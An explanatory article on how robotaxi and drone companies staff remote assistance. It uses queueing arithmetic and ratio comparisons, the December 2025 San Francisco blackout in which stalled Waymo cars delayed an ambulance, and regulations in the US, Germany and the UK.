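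Some companies combine the two remote jobs. In a letter to Markey, Tesla said that remote staff for its driverless service in Austin normally give advice or simple commands. As a last resort they may drive a car remotely, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits it to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels about 2.2 metres in the time a signal takes to make a half-second round trip between car and operator. Waymo has a narrower tool, which lets a specialist move a stopped car at 2 mph from a fast lane onto the shoulder. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

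When a Waymo car sends a request, software assigns it to a free assistant with the right training, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. Assistants don't watch cars between requests, which spares them hours of passive monitoring but means they start each request knowing nothing about what the car has been doing.

The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a counterexample. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but if it asks for help because it can't interpret a scene, it has no easy way to check the answer.

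### What 43 vehicles per assistant means

Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 assistants gives about 43 cars per assistant. Waymo didn't publish this ratio and told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratios were confidential. The Chinese robotaxi companies WeRide and Pony.ai have given their own ratios.

| Fleet | Vehicles per remote operator | Most help per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 1.4 minutes |
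| WeRide | 40 | 1.5 minutes |
| WeRide, a year earlier | 10 | 6 minutes |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Pony.ai | 20 | 3 minutes |

The last column divides 60 minutes by the ratio. It assumes every vehicle is on the road and operators never pause. If only half of Waymo's cars were out, each could get up to 2.8 minutes of help an hour.

WeRide's own ratios range from 3 to 40, so a ratio may depend on local rules or the age of a service as well as the software. According to Human Progress, a website enthusiastic about the technology, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. Part of the rise in Chinese ratios may therefore be due to that change.

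Waymo's weekly figures can be used to calculate the most time assistants could spend on an average trip, regardless of how many cars are out. Keeping seventy assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of assistance a week. The cars make about 400,000 trips and drive about 4 million miles in that time, so assistants can spend at most 1.8 minutes on an average trip, or about 11 seconds per mile.

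But a limit on total time doesn't show how often cars need help, or how urgently. An allowance of 1.4 minutes an hour could cover fourteen six-second questions, which require fast answers, or one 14-minute rescue every ten hours, which requires people who can manage a crash scene. According to Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

Human Progress argues that if 70 people can cover 3,000 vehicles, the system must handle the vast majority of situations alone. This is right in terms of time, because that staffing allows an average of only 1.4 minutes of human attention per vehicle per hour, or 2.3% of the hour. But it doesn't show how many trips would have failed without that help. A car that needed one five-second answer to get past a roadworks sign on a 20-minute trip would have driven unaided for 99.6% of the trip, but without the answer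 its passenger might not have arrived.

Even a count of requests could mislead, because a high number could reflect caution rather than a need for help. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars sometimes send requests when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve a vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A more useful measure would be the share of trips in which a car could not have continued without an answer.

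The share of requests with a given cause also doesn't show how busy remote assistants are. The robotaxi company Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, but it did not disclose the totals. If Motional had 100 interactions per thousand miles in 2022, about 10 were for other reasons. If those other requests stayed at 10, the total would have fallen to about 11 by 2026. If they rose to 94, the total would still be 100, and the assistants would be just as busy.

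The 70 people on duty are only part of the workforce. Covering one seat day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so 70 seats need 294 people, or about one for every ten cars. Holidays, sickness and breaks raise that number. The shuttle company May Mobility gives its assistants ten minutes off for every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch, so they spend 6 hours and 55 minutes of an 8¼-hour day at their screens. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts. Neither the 70 nor the 294 includes the field crews who collect stranded vehicles.

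The ratio will also have to change as fleets grow. Citing Semafor, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October 2026. If Waymo reached 20,000 cars and kept 43 for each assistant, it would need about 467 assistants on duty. If it kept only 70 assistants on duty, each car could get no more than 13 seconds of help an hour on average.

### Sharing one pool of assistants

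An assistant who finishes a request takes the next one from any car. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each needs help once an hour, and each request takes one minute. Fifty requests arrive every minute, so on average 50 of the 70 assistants are busy.

The company could instead give each assistant 43 cars of her own. She would be equally busy on average, but the cars would wait much longer. The table uses the same assumptions as the warehouse queue.

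| Arrangement | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, each with her own cars | about 2 in 3 | nearly 2 minutes |
| 10 pools of 7 assistants | about 1 in 3 | just under 10 seconds |
| 1 pool of 70 assistants | fewer than 1 in 200 | well under a second |

If each assistant handles a separate group of cars, one may have three calls waiting while another has none. If the assistants share all the calls, the idle one can take one of those waiting. A large fleet can therefore cost less per car to staff than a small one with the same software.

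Real pools are less flexible than this calculation assumes. Waymo's assistants can take only the types of requests they have qualified for, and a US-based event response team handles collisions and other complex emergencies. A team of seven such specialists would behave like one of the small pools in the table, even if dozens of other assistants were free.

Pooling works well when cars have unrelated problems, but it adds no capacity when they all have the same one. Suppose every car requests help three times as often as usual. Requests arrive at 150 a minute and the assistants can finish 70, so the backlog at first grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, about 600 cars are waiting, rather than 800, because waiting cars don't send new requests. The backlog levels off at about 1,600 stopped cars, more than half the fleet. By then a new request waits about 22 minutes.

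Even if the assistants cut the time per request from 60 seconds to 45, they can finish only 93 a minute, still far short of 150, and they may make more mistakes. To keep the backlog below 200 cars, the company has to reduce the number of requests within about two and a half minutes of the start of the surge. If the surge comes from one city, cars in every other city that shares the pool also wait, unless the company reserves some assistants for them.

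### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first request confirmation from an assistant that they can cross, and wait for the reply. This precaution is reasonable for one broken light, but in the blackout many cars sent these requests at about the same time.

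The timeline combines filings to the California commission by Waymo (2026) and SFMTA (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). SFMTA's filing also covers the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights start to fail |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
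| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is fully blocking a street near a fire |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its rides |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

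Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, so someone had to fetch it after at most about 64. The number of stops is a poor measure of harm because it includes ordinary congestion and gives a two-minute stop in a queue the same weight as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance.

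The cars also made more than 7,000 successful crossings of junctions with dark traffic lights that Saturday, according to a company figure quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The weak point was a rule that made some cars wait for a person when thousands of crossings needed a decision.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

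The two sides disagree about the extent of the problem. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) covered a hearing at which Waymo's representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The city admits that its records can't cleanly separate the cars' effects from the outage's. It also thinks they miss many incidents, because its staff were busy with the emergency. Both sides had a stake in the commission's next rules, but the ambulance delay is specific and serious however many other incidents there were.

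Like the remote assistants, Waymo's hotline for emergency crews had a backlog. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. Field crews were a third limit. City staff first called about the car blocking the ambulance at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when a crew would arrive. If each of 64 retrievals took a crew half an hour, and all 64 had to happen within the same hour, the company would need 32 crews, however many remote assistants it had.

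Suspending rides didn't immediately end the problem either. Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Cars still had to park or return to their depots, and some may have had to cross more dark junctions on the way. A company that doesn't suspend rides until its assistants have fallen behind may not be able to clear the streets quickly.

Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, calling the event an "operational management failure". This seems fair, because the lights had been failing for about five hours before the surge and the city had complained about the hotline before. On one afternoon in June 2025, the city's dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response.

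Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, so cars there need to request help less often. The second change deals with the cause more directly, because one person's decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. In the terms used for swarms, the work goes from O(*n*) to O(1). But this approach works only for problems someone has anticipated, and a mobile network failure could stop the message from reaching the cars.

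Tesla told the commission that its own cars had completed all their rides that day. Those cars had drivers, who could decide on the spot how to handle a dark junction. The comparison shows how having a driver in every car helps in an emergency, but it does not show that Tesla's software would have coped better on its own.

### When it is safe to stop

A company can have 43 cars for each assistant only because a late answer normally causes a delay and nothing worse. A car that can't continue puts itself in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over or coming to a controlled stop, and can then wait for a person. If it couldn't stop safely by itself, someone would have to be ready to respond within seconds, as in Tempe, and could hardly look after 42 other cars.

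If nobody answers an Aurora lorry's request for help, the lorry is supposed to do something safe by itself, such as pull off the freeway. Vehicles from Motional and the delivery and robotaxi company Nuro stop if they lose their connection. If a remote assistant can't resolve a problem, Motional may send someone in person. Zoox, which runs purpose-built robotaxis, monitors how busy its assistants are. When they are overloaded, it can bring in more people, move requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking robotaxis out of service early is probably the most useful of these in a surge, because it reduces future requests.

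Markey's office objects that this fallback assumes a vehicle can reach a safe place without help, and the blackout showed that the objection is sound. A car stopped at a dark junction is very unlikely to hit anyone, but it may block an ambulance, and waiting there makes things worse. Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on where it happens, how long it lasts and who needs to get past.

If remote assistants took requests in the order they arrived, a car blocking a fire engine could wait behind dozens of cars in quiet streets. The earlier rule, which ranks requests by harm per second divided by the length of the job, would put the blocking car first. But the car may not be able to identify what it is blocking. Firefighters and dispatchers know, so their calls should be able to move a car to the front of the queue. If they have to wait on hold on a separate hotline, the assistants don't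 get this information when it is most useful.

Markey's office emphasises signal delay, which it found ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. That extra tenth of a second could matter for remote driving, but it is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes when a car is waiting for advice. A delayed picture could still mislead an assistant if the scene changes, so the car needs to check the advice against what its sensors detect when it acts.

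A drone can't wait indefinitely for an operator, because hovering drains its battery. Suppose 20 delivery drones lose satellite positioning at the same time, each can hover for five minutes, and their only operator needs a minute to help each one. She can help five before the other 15 have to land by themselves. The designer therefore needs enough safe landing places for most of the fleet, even if drones normally need one only occasionally.

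Delivery robots on pavements are light and slow, so stopping is usually harmless, but a stopped robot can still endanger someone by blocking their way. In October 2019, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair reported that a Starship delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road, leaving her in danger from the traffic behind her. The university paused the robots' trial.

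### When several operators share the robots

The calculation for the pool assumes that assistants don't interfere with each other. In *Teamwork in controlling multiple robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012), each of 24 pairs of operators supervised 24 robots in a simulated search and rescue mission. Some pairs shared all the robots, while in others each person had 12. Pairs who shared the robots reported lower workload, talked to each other more and spent less time steering robots by hand.

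The researchers also had the software prompt or force operators to move on when they spent too long on one robot. Overall, this neither improved nor worsened performance, so reminders to hurry may not clear a backlog.

Michael Lewis and colleagues reported a related experiment in 2010, in which 30 pairs of operators each controlled 24 simulated robots. Some pairs split the robots between them, some made one person the assistant, and others shared authority over all the robots. Pairs who shared authority tended to do best, but the pairs chose how to organise themselves, so better operators may have been more willing to share. Automatic route planning also improved performance.

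These results support pooling, with some reservations. The pairs could talk to each other, and they looked after the same few robots throughout a session. Robotaxi assistants may work on different continents, see a car for a few seconds and receive requests assigned by software. Assigning requests this way prevents two people from helping the same car, but makes it harder for anyone to notice that 50 cars have sent the same request. The company needs software or a dedicated person to look for such patterns.

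In the earlier office-search experiments, a full panel of alarms seemed to distract operators from their main job. This suggests letting assistants concentrate on one request at a time while a shift leader watches the whole queue.

A company can test its pool by replaying recorded requests to a full shift at three times the normal rate. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training, so it has suitable material. The test should measure wrong answers as well as waiting times. Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and speed, and these goals are most likely to conflict during a surge. The test should also include calls from emergency crews, since the same event can overload both queues.

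### Rules on ratios and remote staff

The clearest limit on how many robots one person may operate is the United States' rule for small drones. Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules allows a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. Companies that stage light shows use such waivers to let one pilot run hundreds of drones, which follow preset paths over an area the organisers keep clear.

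In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's line of sight. The proposal would move much of the responsibility from the individual pilot to the company and let one person oversee several highly automated aircraft. It would also limit fleet size for companies with the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, for example to 100 active drones for package delivery. A limit on fleet size restricts how many drones can fail together, which a limit on how many drones each person oversees doesn't do.

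Recent rules for road vehicles focus on what remote staff do and who may do it. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulations California adopted on 28 April 2026 distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants and set training and qualification standards for both. Remote drivers need a dedicated permit. An earlier draft would have required one for assistants too, but the final version requires only a valid driving licence.

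Whether remote operators need US driving licences was already in dispute. Tesla told the California commission in February that the state required all remote operators to hold them, but that was Tesla's own reading of the rules. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Markey's office considers this inadequate. A US licence would show that someone had once passed a test on American road rules, but a test on the requests that operators receive from the cars would be more relevant to the job.

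The Californian regulations also require companies to respond promptly when officials send an electronic message telling vehicles to leave an area. According to Digital Policy Alert, the provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch off its automated driving or approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

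In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a licence for companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey, and the Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. In separate advice in 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended banning remote driving from overseas, partly because the authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver abroad.

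The one advantage of a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting people and vehicles. If San Francisco had required one assistant for every three cars, the 829 cars in the blackout area would have had 276 assistants. They might have cleared the requests, but the rule wouldn't have provided any field crews. It would also cost as much for a fleet that rarely needed help as for one that needed it constantly.

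San Francisco instead asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them with local agencies and update them as the fleets grow. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules should address. The city has the better case, because the harm came from how the whole operation handled a surge, which neither a ratio nor a licence check would measure. A regulator could require companies to show in a drill that they can answer emergency crews and clear a blocked street within a set time.

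To choose that time, the city would need to know where cars stop and for how long. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its total for the blackout, but it still claims that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports is confidential.
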